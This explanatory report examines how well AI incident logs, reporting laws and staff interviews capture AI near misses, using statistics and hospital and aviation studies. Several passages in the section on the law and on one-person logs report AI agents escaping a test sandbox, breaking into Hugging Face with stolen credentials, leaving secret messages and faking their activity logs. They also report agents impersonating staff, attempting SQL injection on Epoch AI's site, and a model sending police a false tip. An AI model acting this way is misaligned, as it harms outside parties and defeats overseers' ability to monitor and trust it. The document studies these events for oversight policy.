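| Capture rate | Example | Chance of an empty month if the average is 30 events | Highest monthly average that an empty month can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | Wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft | practically zero | 3 |
| 35% | Harm to US hospital patients, low estimate | 0.003% | 9 |
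| 2.4% | Illustration | 49% | 125 |
| 1.3% | Serious prescribing errors, Sydney | 68% | 230 |
| 0.12% | All prescribing errors, Sydney | 96% | 2,500 |

An airport with no recorded bird strikes for a month probably had very few, but an empty AI log is only weak evidence that an office had few near misses. Suppose the manager thinks the office is equally likely to average five near misses a month or 30. If the log captures 2.4% of near misses, an empty month raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to about 65%. If it captured 35%, an empty month would raise that probability to more than 99.9%.

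An empty log is stronger evidence the longer it stays empty, as long as the capture rate stays the same. After twelve empty months, the limit falls from 125 near misses a month to about ten. An office that really had 30 a month would have less than a one in 5,000 chance of an empty log for the whole year.

But the capture rate may well have changed. The formula depends only on the product of c and L, so a tenfold drop in reporting produces the same log as a tenfold drop in near misses from a better AI system. Reporting could easily drop, for instance if staff forget that the log exists or stop using it because nobody replied to their earlier reports.

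A log with entries is ambiguous in the same way. At a capture rate of 2.4%, a single entry suggests around 42 near misses, and training that persuades staff to report twice as often will double the entries without any change in the AI system. The formula also assumes that reports are independent. If they come in clumps, or if one person writes most of them and goes on holiday, empty months will be a little more common than the formula predicts.

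### What the law leaves out

A public authority's log can also be empty because the law doesn't require anyone to report the events in question. This differs from a low capture rate, because even full compliance would add no entries.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives them 15 days from discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

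An event that harms nobody counts only if it involves certain kinds of deception by a model, so the system excludes most near misses. The threshold for harm can also be very high. One category depends on "catastrophic risk", which a committee analysis for the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar approach in New York's RAISE Act, which applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train. Developers must test and audit these models and have a process for reporting. The act also creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power overlooks AI agents, whose risk depends more on how much freedom they have and which tools they can use. They also warn that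 the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

The EU's AI Act also covers only realised harm. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, adds detail on what to report and when. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including some in which nobody is hurt, but it would not cover a breach that almost happened.

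Three US federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, went further in October 2026, though only in voluntary guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance, which defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for developers to share both kinds of event with the government.

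### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested California's threshold. OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

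Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, did not connect it to its own test until days later. If Hugging Face had also missed the intrusion, it might not have appeared in any log.

The break-in affected another company's systems, so it was an incident and not just a near miss. Yet Jonathan Snow, who leads homeland security at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it did not meet SB 53's threshold. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow also said that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack. Those earlier events sound like the near misses that reporting is meant to reveal.

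Snow's reading of the law is reasonable, but the deception category leaves some doubt. After the hearing, the research group METR published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Sidhu and colleagues describe the exclusion as applying to tests designed to provoke deception, and this test was designed to measure hacking. The law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and Cal OES might still conclude that the faked logs did not.

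Other companies had similar events that they hadn't disclosed. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted containment failures, and warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others didn't mean they had had none. By the hearing on 10 August, Meta had disclosed one too. Anthropic found its three failures only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search its test records. The silence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in June was therefore not a sign of safety.

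Developers also discover some events long after they happen. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, so even a log kept honestly would have had no entry for it in August. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer can't miss it for an incident it never discovers.

Discovery is harder still for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nick Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the hearing that these developers can't observe how people use a model after its release. An empty log at such a developer reveals almost nothing about the downloaded copies.

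### How many reports have arrived

As of early December 2026, California has not published how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any had come in. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Snow said the incidents then in the news had come to light through voluntary disclosure rather than a legal obligation.

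The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check them. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Both developers and members of the public can submit reports, but the law requires the office to review only those from developers.

New York and the European Commission do not appear to have published counts either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, so they have received at least one notification.

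A zero in California's first summary would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing met the threshold, which is plausible given how high it is, or that a developer didn't discover or didn't report an incident that did. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Hospitals don't always report harm, even when the law requires it. For *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, HHS OIG looked at the 94 harm events that hospitals had captured in their own systems. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five. The rules excluded 84% of the events, and hospitals failed to report two thirds of the rest. An authority that saw only those five reports would have had a very poor idea of how often patients were harmed.

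### Should the law require more?

GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, published its brief in September 2026 in response to the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The brief, by Zaheed Kara, argues that current rules in US states and the EU don't reliably ensure that developers report such events, that anyone independent investigates them or that other companies learn from them. It makes seven recommendations:

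1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include events that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an action to the AI agent that took it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which limit how others can use a report against the company that made it.
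7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would cover events that the law now leaves out, such as the Hugging Face incident and the earlier behaviour that OpenAI had noticed, both of which happened during testing. The fourth and fifth matter as well, because covering more events doesn't help anyone notice them. Without good records, a developer may not know that one of its agents was responsible for an attack. The sixth deals with events that a company has noticed but would prefer not to disclose.

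California may adopt something similar. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California's governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, set mandatory safety standards and require independent oversight. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company has also asked the state to add to SB 53.

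Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of rigid technical rules, because this leaves companies room to experiment and bases regulation on demonstrated risks. That is a good argument against regulating hypothetical harms but a weaker one against reporting near misses, which have actually happened and can help show which risks are real.

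Wei and Heim raise a more practical objection, that low thresholds would produce more reports than the system could handle. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An AI developer may run thousands of agents in a single round of testing, and many will do small things that nobody asked for. A threshold like the one in the federal guidance, which requires a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, would exclude many trivial cases, although companies would still have to judge which risks were foreseeable.

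Mandatory reporting could also make companies less open. The three companies described their incidents voluntarily, and Bauer-Kahan thought their accounts were probably more useful to the state than what SB 53 would have produced. Hoefer points out that a candid report may contain what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to show what a company knew and when. If developers had to report every near miss, their lawyers might insist on saying as little as possible. But voluntary disclosure depends on companies still thinking it is in their interest, and in the Hugging Face case the victim had already gone public.

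The inspector general's hospital figures allow a rough comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting. Hospitals reported five of the 15 events they were required to report (33%) and seven of the 79 they were not required to report (9%). The duty to report may have made some difference, but the mandatory group was very small and probably contained more serious events, which staff may have been readier to report anyway.

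If AI developers reported a third of the near misses they knew about, an authority that received no reports in a year could use the formula above to rule out an average of more than about nine known near misses a year across the whole industry. It would still know nothing about near misses that the developers hadn't noticed.

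## When most reports come from one person

The formula for an empty month assumes that every near miss has the same chance of being logged. That assumption fails in an office where one employee reports diligently and the others hardly report at all. The office's log has high reporter concentration, meaning that most entries come from one or a few people. The manager then has to ask how much the log reflects the AI system rather than that one employee.

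### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the top reporter's share of the entries, but it ignores how the remaining entries are divided. The top share is 50% whether two people file half the entries each or one person files half and fifty others file 1% each.

The effective number of reporters takes everyone's share into account. To calculate it, square each person's share of the entries, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

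effective number of reporters = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The result is ten if ten people file equally and one if a single person files everything. For the two logs with a top share of 50%, it is 2.0 and 3.9. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

Suppose ten people each meet four near misses a month. Nine of them report 2% of what they meet and the tenth reports 60%.

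| | Near misses a month | Capture rate | Expected entries | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reporter | 4 | 60% | 2.40 | 77% |
| Nine colleagues together | 36 | 2% | 0.72 | 23% |
| Whole office | 40 | 7.8% | 3.12 | 100% |

The effective number of reporters is 1.7, in an office of ten.

If the keen reporter goes on leave for a month and their work waits for them, the expected number of entries falls by 77%, to 0.72, even though colleagues still meet 36 near misses and the AI system is as error-prone as before. If colleagues also take over the absent reporter's work, all 40 near misses still happen, but the expected number of entries is only 0.8. The chance of a month with no entries rises from about 4% when the reporter is present to 49% when they are away and their work waits.

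The manager can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If all ten people report 2% of near misses, the manager can expect 0.8 entries a month. If one of them starts reporting 60%, entries nearly quadruple. If the office switched to a new AI model in the same month, the manager may well blame the model for the increase.

Both measures need a reasonable number of entries. A month with three entries can't show more than three effective reporters, however evenly the staff report. Even over a year with 37 entries, ten equally diligent people would typically count as about eight effective reporters, because chance makes their shares uneven. The office in the example would still come out below two.

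### Why one person reports so much

At least four situations can produce the same lopsided log. The reporter may use AI more than anyone else, have a lower threshold for what counts as a near miss, or feel more strongly that people ought to report. Logging may also be their job, in which case colleagues mention errors to them and they fill in the form.

If everyone were equally likely to report a near miss, the top reporter would need to encounter 30 times as many as each colleague to file 77% of the entries. That is possible if one person does nearly all the AI work, which the software's usage records would show.

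Differences in reporting habits also have to be large. In the office from the first section, where staff noticed 70% of near misses and the log captured 2.1%, an employee with the same judgement who wrote up everything they considered reportable would capture 21%. One who considered everything reportable but wrote up the usual 10% would capture 7%. To reach 60%, a person who notices as much as their colleagues has to write up 86% of what they notice, which takes both a low threshold for what is reportable and a strong sense of duty. Someone who noticed more could reach 60% while writing up a smaller share.

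| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| More exposure to AI | Everyone files about as many entries per AI-assisted task, and the reporter does far more of these tasks |
| Lower threshold | Given the same sample errors, the reporter marks more of them as worth reporting than colleagues do |
| Stronger sense of duty | Everyone marks the same samples, but only the reporter writes such errors up |
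| Formal role | Most entries describe errors that someone else noticed |

The sample errors are probably the most useful of these checks, and ten short descriptions might be enough. Comparing the seriousness of real entries is less reliable, partly because the nine colleagues together file only about nine a year. Colleagues may also make the effort only for serious errors, so a dutiful reporter's entries could look milder on average even if everyone agreed on what counts. Checking for a formal role requires a form with separate fields for who noticed the error and who filed the report.

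When the top reporter changes jobs, later entries also give some evidence of why they reported so much. If the reason was a low threshold for reporting or a sense of duty, entries should rise in their new team. If it was heavy use of AI or a formal role, their successor should become the top reporter, since those usually stay with the job.

In the South Australian survey, doctors were much more likely than nurses to say they didn't know whose job it was to report, so a hospital's log may overrepresent what nurses see. An office could have a similar divide if, for example, IT staff assume that users will report AI errors and users assume that IT staff will.

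### Who submits to the public database

The AI Incident Database publishes the names of its submitters, so outsiders can measure how much it relies on a few people. Nobody is paid or required to submit incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents the database held on 5 May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them, including Daniel Atherton with 149 (23%) and Khoa Lam with 93 (14%). Another 96 (15%) were submitted anonymously.

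The effective number of reporters is between about nine and twelve, based on Agarwal and Nene's counts. The lower figure assumes that one person filed all the anonymous entries, and the higher figure assumes that 96 different people did. The number could be lower still if some named submitters also filed anonymously. Even twelve is small for a database open to the whole world, although the top submitter's share is well below the 77% in the invented office. AIAAIC, another public collection, does not disclose its contributors, so the same calculation isn't possible there.

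The most likely explanation is that the main submitters have a formal role, or something close to one. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), written by the database's founder, credits an "editorial community" with keeping the database current. The editors rely mostly on published accounts, so the main submitters need not have been near the events.

Their interests can still affect what the database contains. In September 2026, the home page of the AI Incident Database showed five recent incidents, four from news stories and one from a prosecutor's press release. In two, police officers had used the same brand of licence-plate reader to track women they were or had been involved with. One of these came from an October 2022 news story. Perhaps someone who had found one case went looking for others. If so, a chart of new entries by month would show a cluster in September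 2026 caused by an editor's search, not by a sudden rise in misuse.

Any work that uses the database is limited to the same selection of incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to sort the database's reports into standard categories so that policymakers can follow trends, but better sorting can't add incidents that nobody submitted.

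McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share incident reports, which would have made the database much less dependent on its editors. Eight years later, this has largely not happened. Companies know the most about their own failures, but fear of lawsuits discourages them from keeping candid records. Many instead collect user complaints and bug reports, without calling them incidents. McGregor thinks governments find it politically difficult to gather data that could increase the liability of powerful companies.

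Reports in a workplace log could be more or less concentrated among a few people than those in the database, because the database draws on editors who read the news, while a workplace log depends on staff describing what happened in their own work. Still, the database shows that opening a form to everyone doesn't ensure that many people will use it.

### What goes wrong with a one-person log

Suppose the person who files most of the reports uses AI to draft letters to clients, while a colleague uses it to sort job applications. The log fills up with accurate reports of invented rulings in the letters, so the manager pays for a tool that checks citations. The AI may also be rejecting good applicants, but nobody has reported that, so the log covers only one person's work.

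The reporter may also suffer for reporting. They file 30 times as many entries as each colleague, although all ten people have the same number of near misses. A manager who counts entries by name could easily conclude that this employee is careless with AI or complains too much. If the reporter senses this and cuts back to reporting 2% of their near misses, like everyone else, the office loses about three quarters of its entries.

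Colleagues may assume that someone else is handling the reporting. People feel less obliged to act when someone else could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The assumption makes some sense for an error that the whole team saw, but not for one that a colleague deletes from a draft, because the keen reporter never sees it. The drop in colleagues' reporting is also hard to spot from the total. If all nine colleagues halved their reporting from 2% to 1%, the office's entries would fall by only 12%.

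An absence can leave a gap in the supervision of AI agents, as a case from October 2026 shows. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for benchmark answers that were not there. They looked for hidden parts of the site, posed as Epoch staff by name and job title, and attempted an SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one.

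Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. According to Neely, Trajectory acknowledges in its own report that there was a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave.

Neely mentions the manager's leave only in passing, so we can't conclude that the manager would have stopped the agents. The gap was also in the oversight of a test, and an unstaffed log alone would not have let the agents reach the website. But the invented office has a similar weakness, because when one person's absence leaves a gap, the AI system keeps working with fewer people watching it.

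Two organisations could report what happened, and Neely argues that each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. In an office, an employee who deletes a false ruling from a draft is usually the only person who could report it.

### The case for a dedicated reporter

Having one person file most of the reports can be a reasonable arrangement. Someone who knows the form can file a report much faster than colleagues who have to look up how it works each time. The colleagues only have to mention the error to that person, which spares them most of the effort that deters people from reporting.

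A dedicated reporter can also keep the categories consistent. Agarwal and Nene warn that people classify incidents and harms differently depending on their experience and understanding. If one employee files an invented ruling under "legal" and another files the same error under "accuracy", the pattern is easy to miss. A single reporter avoids this, but one who misunderstands a category will get it wrong every time. The categories also take work to define. After eight years, the database's editors are still refining their criteria for what to accept, according to McGregor.

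However, consistent sorting doesn't necessarily require a single reporter. Staff could describe errors in their own words and let one editor, or software, classify them. MIT ran a pilot comparing eight language models with two expert reviewers to test whether the models could classify incidents as consistently as people do. If they can, consistency is a better reason to have a single classifier than a single reporter.

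A diligent reporter's entries also give a good measure of near misses in their own work. If this person reports 60% of their near misses, a month without entries rules out an average of more than about five a month. For a colleague who reports 2%, the limit is about 150. The manager could also estimate the total for the office. The diligent reporter's 2.4 entries imply four near misses, so ten people doing similar work would meet 40. If the office's 3.12 entries had come evenly from all ten people, nobody's work would be as well measured.

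The estimate assumes that the reporter captures 60% and that their colleagues' work is similar, but the manager may not know whether either is true. An independent count could check the capture rate. To account for differences in work, the office could rotate the role of diligent reporter, giving it to someone in client letters one quarter and someone in recruitment the next. Some people will do it less conscientiously than others, so changing the reporter will probably change the number of entries too.

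A firm that prefers to keep one reporter can still name a deputy and record who noticed each error, as long as it considers that these details can identify people in a small team. It should also mark in the log when the reporter was away, because an empty month is then weaker evidence that near misses were few. In the invented office, an empty month with the keen reporter at work rules out an average of more than about 38 near misses a month. With the reporter on leave, that limit rises to about 150, well above the office's usual 40.

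## Asking staff directly

The keen reporter's nine colleagues encounter 36 near misses a month and log fewer than one. If they notice 70% of the 36, they could describe about 25 when asked. Asking for such accounts, known as elicitation, can take at least four forms.

| Way of asking | Steps | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form at the end of every shift | Each person ticks what went wrong, or ticks that nothing did, and hands the form in | A minute or so per person per shift, plus someone to count the forms | Errors nobody noticed, and people who tick "nothing" out of habit |
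| Standing question in a meeting | The chair asks the same question every time and someone notes the answers | A few minutes of everybody's time | People who are absent or won't speak in front of colleagues |
| Confidential interview | An interviewer talks to one person at a time and writes up each event | A trained interviewer's time | People nobody interviews, and those who stay cautious even in private |
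| Large survey | Researchers draw a random sample, ask everyone the same questions about a fixed period and calculate rates | Long preparation and thousands of interviews | Rare events, and most of the detail about causes |

A nil return is a form on which a person has to state that nothing went wrong. If seven of ten employees hand in nil returns and three hand in nothing, the manager knows that three people have yet to answer. In an ordinary log, all ten would look the same. A nil return can still be false, because ticking "nothing happened" is the quickest way to finish the form, and someone who does it every day may stop thinking about the question.

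### A month of shift forms in Bern

In *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department*, Küng, Carrel and colleagues (2013) tried out nil returns at the University Hospital of Bern. The department's 119 nurses were eligible, and those who took part each received a pocket booklet of 50 slips. Throughout October 2009, they were to fill in a slip after every medication error, or tick a box saying there had been none if a shift passed without one. The other boxes listed particular errors, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient or finding a prescription illegible. Nurses dropped the unsigned slips into a box on the ward and kept using the hospital's ordinary incident system.

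Nurses returned 987 slips, a response rate of 84%. Of these, 650 reported no error, 288 reported an error, and 49 reported an error that the nurse had stopped in time. The ordinary reporting system received seven reports that month, so the slips brought in 41 times as many errors. Only eight of the 288 errors had any consequence for the patient, such as extra monitoring, and none caused harm.

| Kind of error | Slips | Ordinary system |
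|---|---|---|
| Dose given at the wrong time | 139 | 1 |
| Prescription illegible, incomplete or wrong | 84 | 0 |
| Prescription copied wrongly | 38 | 2 |
| Wrong dose or wrong drug | 26 | 4 |
| Wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by injection | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 288 | 7 |

Nearly half of the errors were doses given more than 30 minutes early or late, which many nurses may never have thought to report in the ordinary system. For a wrong dose or a wrong drug, which any nurse would recognise as an error, nurses made 26 reports on the slips and four in the ordinary system. The numbers are small, but that is only a 6.5-fold difference, so much of the 41-fold difference seems to come from the kinds of error recorded on the slips.

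Asking alone doesn't explain the rest either. The slips were anonymous, whereas some nurses may have worried that logging in to the ordinary system would identify them. The slips also needed no computer and spelled out what counted as an error. The lead investigator had gone through the boxes with every nurse, and the researchers offered daily information rounds.

Changes like these can raise reporting even if nobody asks for a form after each shift. *Adverse event reporting* (Tevis, Schmocker and Wetterneck, 2020) describes a hospital that introduced trainee doctors to patient safety and simplified its reporting system, after which trainees' reports rose by 230%. To measure the effect of the nil return itself, a hospital could give all its wards the same booklet and ask only half of them for a slip after a shift with nothing to report.

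The nurses probably missed or didn't report many errors. They reported an error in giving medication for about one dose in 150. Küng and colleagues cite a study in which observers at 36 health facilities found errors in one dose in five, or about one in seven without omitted doses, which the slips didn't cover. The definitions of an error differed, but probably not enough to explain a twentyfold gap.

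The most relevant figure for AI is the 49 errors that nurses stopped, because an employee who deletes a false ruling is doing the same thing. Küng and colleagues were surprised that there were so few, since nurses are often the last check before a drug reaches the patient. Perhaps some nurses didn't count an error they had corrected as an error, even when given a box for it. Staff at the Canadian hospital described errors they had caught in much the same way.

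A short form also doesn't change what happens after someone reports. Before the Bern study, the nurse practitioner Victoria Kellogg had devised a similar "shift coupon". She had worked in hospitals where staff avoided the long forms "because no one wanted to deal with the aftermath", according to *How a shift coupon can help hospitals learn more about adverse events* in Today's Hospitalist. An office that copies the idea will also find the boxes harder to write, because nurses learn to check for the right patient, drug, dose, route and time, while people who draft letters with AI have no such list.

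### Doctors who were prompted

The clearest evidence that asking alone increases reporting comes from a veterans' hospital in Denver. In separate three-month blocks, trainee doctors at the morning meeting received daily reminders to report adverse events (harm from medical care), reminders once or twice a week, or none. The more often they were reminded, the more events each doctor reported, both mild and serious. The blocks fell at different times of year, so other things may have changed too, but this is still a fairer test of asking than comparing a new form with an old one.

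*Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events* (O'Neil et al., 1993) checked the adverse events that junior doctors at a teaching hospital reported by internal e-mail against those that reviewers found in the records of the same 3,146 admissions. The doctors reported 89 events and the reviewers found 85, but only 41 patients appeared on both lists. Of the events the doctors reported, 62.5% were preventable, compared with 32% of those the reviewers found. Collecting the doctors' reports cost about $15,000, while the record review cost $54,000.

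The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both methods missed. If each event is treated as one patient, the doctors reported 41 of the 85 events the reviewers found, or 48%. If they were equally likely to report the events the reviewers missed, their 89 reports would be 48% of about 185 events, of which the two methods together found 133. An event that is obvious to the doctor is probably also obvious in the record, so the true total may well be higher.

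In *Confidential clinician-reported surveillance of adverse events among medical inpatients* (Weingart, Ship and Aronson, 2000), fellow doctors interviewed junior doctors during morning rounds at a Boston hospital for 12 weeks, and the researchers also questioned them by e-mail. According to *Confidential interviews find more adverse events*, the junior doctors described 100 adverse events, potential adverse events and other problems with care. The hospital's incident system recorded 58 incidents in the same period, but these included only one of the 57 adverse events that the junior doctors described.

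The most common problem described in the interviews was that somebody had not examined or assessed a patient properly. Such failures of judgement are harder to recognise as incidents than falls are. An AI log could likewise fill with outages and failed logins but omit wrong answers. A manager who saw 58 entries would have little reason to suspect that wrong answers were missing.

Different people also know about different events. Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues tried five methods of finding adverse events with five Dutch family doctors, including reports from the doctors, reports from pharmacists and a survey of patients (*Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, 2008). They found 68 events, each by only one method, and patients supplied the most. An office could similarly ask the clients who receive the letters as well as the staff who write them.

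*Medication-related adverse events in health care* (Laatikainen, Sneck and Turpeinen, 2021) reports that active methods such as patient interviews and record checks can detect up to eight times as much as voluntary reporting, but are expensive and need trained staff in every unit that uses them.

### Interviews about the software

People may talk about errors more readily when the conversation is about something else. Savage, Cornford and colleagues (2010), in *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, interviewed 26 staff at an English hospital about two years after it finished replacing paper drug charts with software. They asked about the system's benefits, its problems and its effect on people's work. They did not ask directly about medication errors, but 17 of the 26 staff described possible errors, 69 in all.

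Two kinds of error came up only in the interviews. Junior doctors described nearly prescribing for the wrong patient after scrolling to the wrong name. Pharmacy staff described doctors picking the drug next to the intended one on a menu, such as methotrexate instead of methotrimeprazine. They thought this mix-up very unlikely in handwriting. A pharmacist who reviewed 75 patients' records for the same project could see that a prescription was wrong, but not whether the doctor had entered it by accident or made a bad choice. The records were better at revealing omissions, such as a missing blood test.

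Many of the 69 accounts concerned things that "could" or "might" happen, and others described near misses by somebody else, so they can't be counted as 69 events. Nobody could calculate an error rate from them, but they show quite precisely how the software misled people. The staff interviews also took fairly little time, about 11 researcher-days compared with about 20 for the record review, not counting the analysis afterwards.

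Nurses were the most guarded. Three of the six described no errors, and Savage and colleagues thought nurses were clearly the most worried about being held personally accountable. So the indirect approach didn't remove the fear of blame.

This is probably the hospital evidence that applies best to AI, because the interviews were about a new tool that people had to use and had opinions about. An employee who would never report an incident may be willing to spend five minutes complaining about the AI system. The interviewer then has to work out which complaints describe something that happened.

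### NASA's survey of pilots

In 1997, NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a telephone survey of American pilots. NASA already ran the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. NAOMS was meant to supply rates by questioning a random sample. NASA intended the survey to be permanent, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

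*The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* (Connors, Mauro and Statler, 2012) is NASA's own account of the survey's design. The team drew up its list of events with the help of 37 pilots in focus groups and nine more in individual interviews. Professional interviewers then phoned randomly chosen pilots and first asked how many hours and flights they had flown in the past 60 days, which gave the denominator for a rate. Next, they asked dozens of questions about particular events, and most of the questions began "How many times did an aircraft in which you were a crewmember...". This wording let pilots report an event without saying who had caused it.

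Eighty-one percent of the eligible pilots the team reached took part. The team completed 25,105 interviews with airline pilots and 4,777 with other pilots between April 2001 and December 2004. The project cost $11.3 million according to AIN's *NASA Set To Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007), which works out to about $380 per interview, including preparation. NASA had also planned to question air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, but interviewing pilots used up the time and money.

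Connors and colleagues had enough data to analyse 43 of the 91 numerical questions about events. The other events were too rare, even with thousands of interviews a year. Over three years, 14 kinds of event became less common, two became more common and 27 showed no significant trend.

In October 2007 the Associated Press, citing an unnamed person familiar with the results, reported that pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government systems showed. That would fit with what hospitals find when they ask staff. But an airliner has at least two pilots, and each would report the same bird strike. Any estimate that scales up from pilots to flights has to allow for this double counting, and it is unclear whether the comparison did.

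NASA had refused the news agency's request for the data, partly on the grounds that the results might damage public confidence in airlines. AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009) says that without that request, the survey "probably would have rested in benign neglect". Under pressure from Congress and the public, NASA's administrator agreed to publish the data. NASA released a raw, heavily redacted version in December 2007 and said it did not intend to analyse it, according to AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008). NASA was worried about exposing the pilots who had answered. GAO shared the concern but pointed out that other agencies have ways of giving sensitive data to suitable researchers, according to a passage quoted in Cowing's *NASA Air Safety Update* (2009).

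An independent committee then advised against using the published data to estimate rates or trends. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) approved of the telephone method and the trained interviewers, but found that the sample had too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones. Some questions were vague, and others asked about things a pilot could hardly know without an investigation, such as the source of smoke. Pilots often rounded their answers, and a substantial share of the non-zero counts were implausibly large.

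Connors and colleagues maintain that the survey measured trends reliably and that well under 1% of the data were extreme outliers. Their description of the data and the committee's can both be true. If 95% of answers to a question are zero, bad values that make up 1% of all answers are 20% of the non-zero ones, and the non-zero answers determine the rate. The committee also had only the redacted data, which grouped answers by year, while NASA's team could follow trends by quarter. NASA's account is still a defence by people with a stake in the project, and the problems with the sample and the questions don't depend on the redaction.

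According to SpaceNews, NASA ended its part by moving the survey to the web and handing it to a pilots' union, which replaced the telephone interviews with the cheaper online version. The web version had drawn a lower response rate in NASA's brief trial.

### How the wording works

The wording of the question affects what staff try to remember. An employee asked "Any incidents?" has to search for events they have already classed as incidents, and most people never class a deleted citation as one. If the question is "What did you have to fix this week?", the employee can answer by recalling something they did, and the interviewer then decides whether it counts as a near miss.

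In the invented office, staff notice 28 near misses a month and judge 8.4 worth reporting. Even if everyone is honest, asking "Any incidents?" can turn up only about eight. Asking what staff fixed could turn up as many as 28, minus any they have forgotten. This is an expectation rather than a finding, because nobody appears to have compared the two questions in a workplace that uses AI. Asking about fixes would still miss the agent that opened the wrong folder, because there was nothing to fix, and the letter that went out with the false ruling still in it.

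People remember more when a question gives them a cue. The NAOMS team had some pilots sort 96 imaginary events into groups, and had others read the list and recall what they could. Pilots seemed to store events partly by cause and partly by phase of flight, so the team grouped its questions that way. It also asked about mild events before serious ones, because recalling a vivid event makes a duller one of the same kind harder to recall. An interviewer who opens with "What's the worst thing the AI has done?" may therefore hear little about milder incidents.

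Records are even better cues. The National Research Council thought NAOMS would have produced more accurate answers if interviewers had asked pilots to consult their logbooks. Chatbot users often have a similar record in their dated list of past conversations.

Interviewers using the critical incident technique ask for a particular event instead of a general impression. They ask what led up to it, what the person did and how it turned out. The psychologist John Flanagan developed the technique from wartime research on aircrews. When 26 first-year hospital doctors were asked in this way about problems caused by poor handovers, they described 25 separate incidents. A complaint such as "The AI is bad at dates" becomes a usable report once the employee can say which date was wrong, in what document, and how they noticed. The technique favours memorable events, so it is a poor way to measure how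 often incidents happen.

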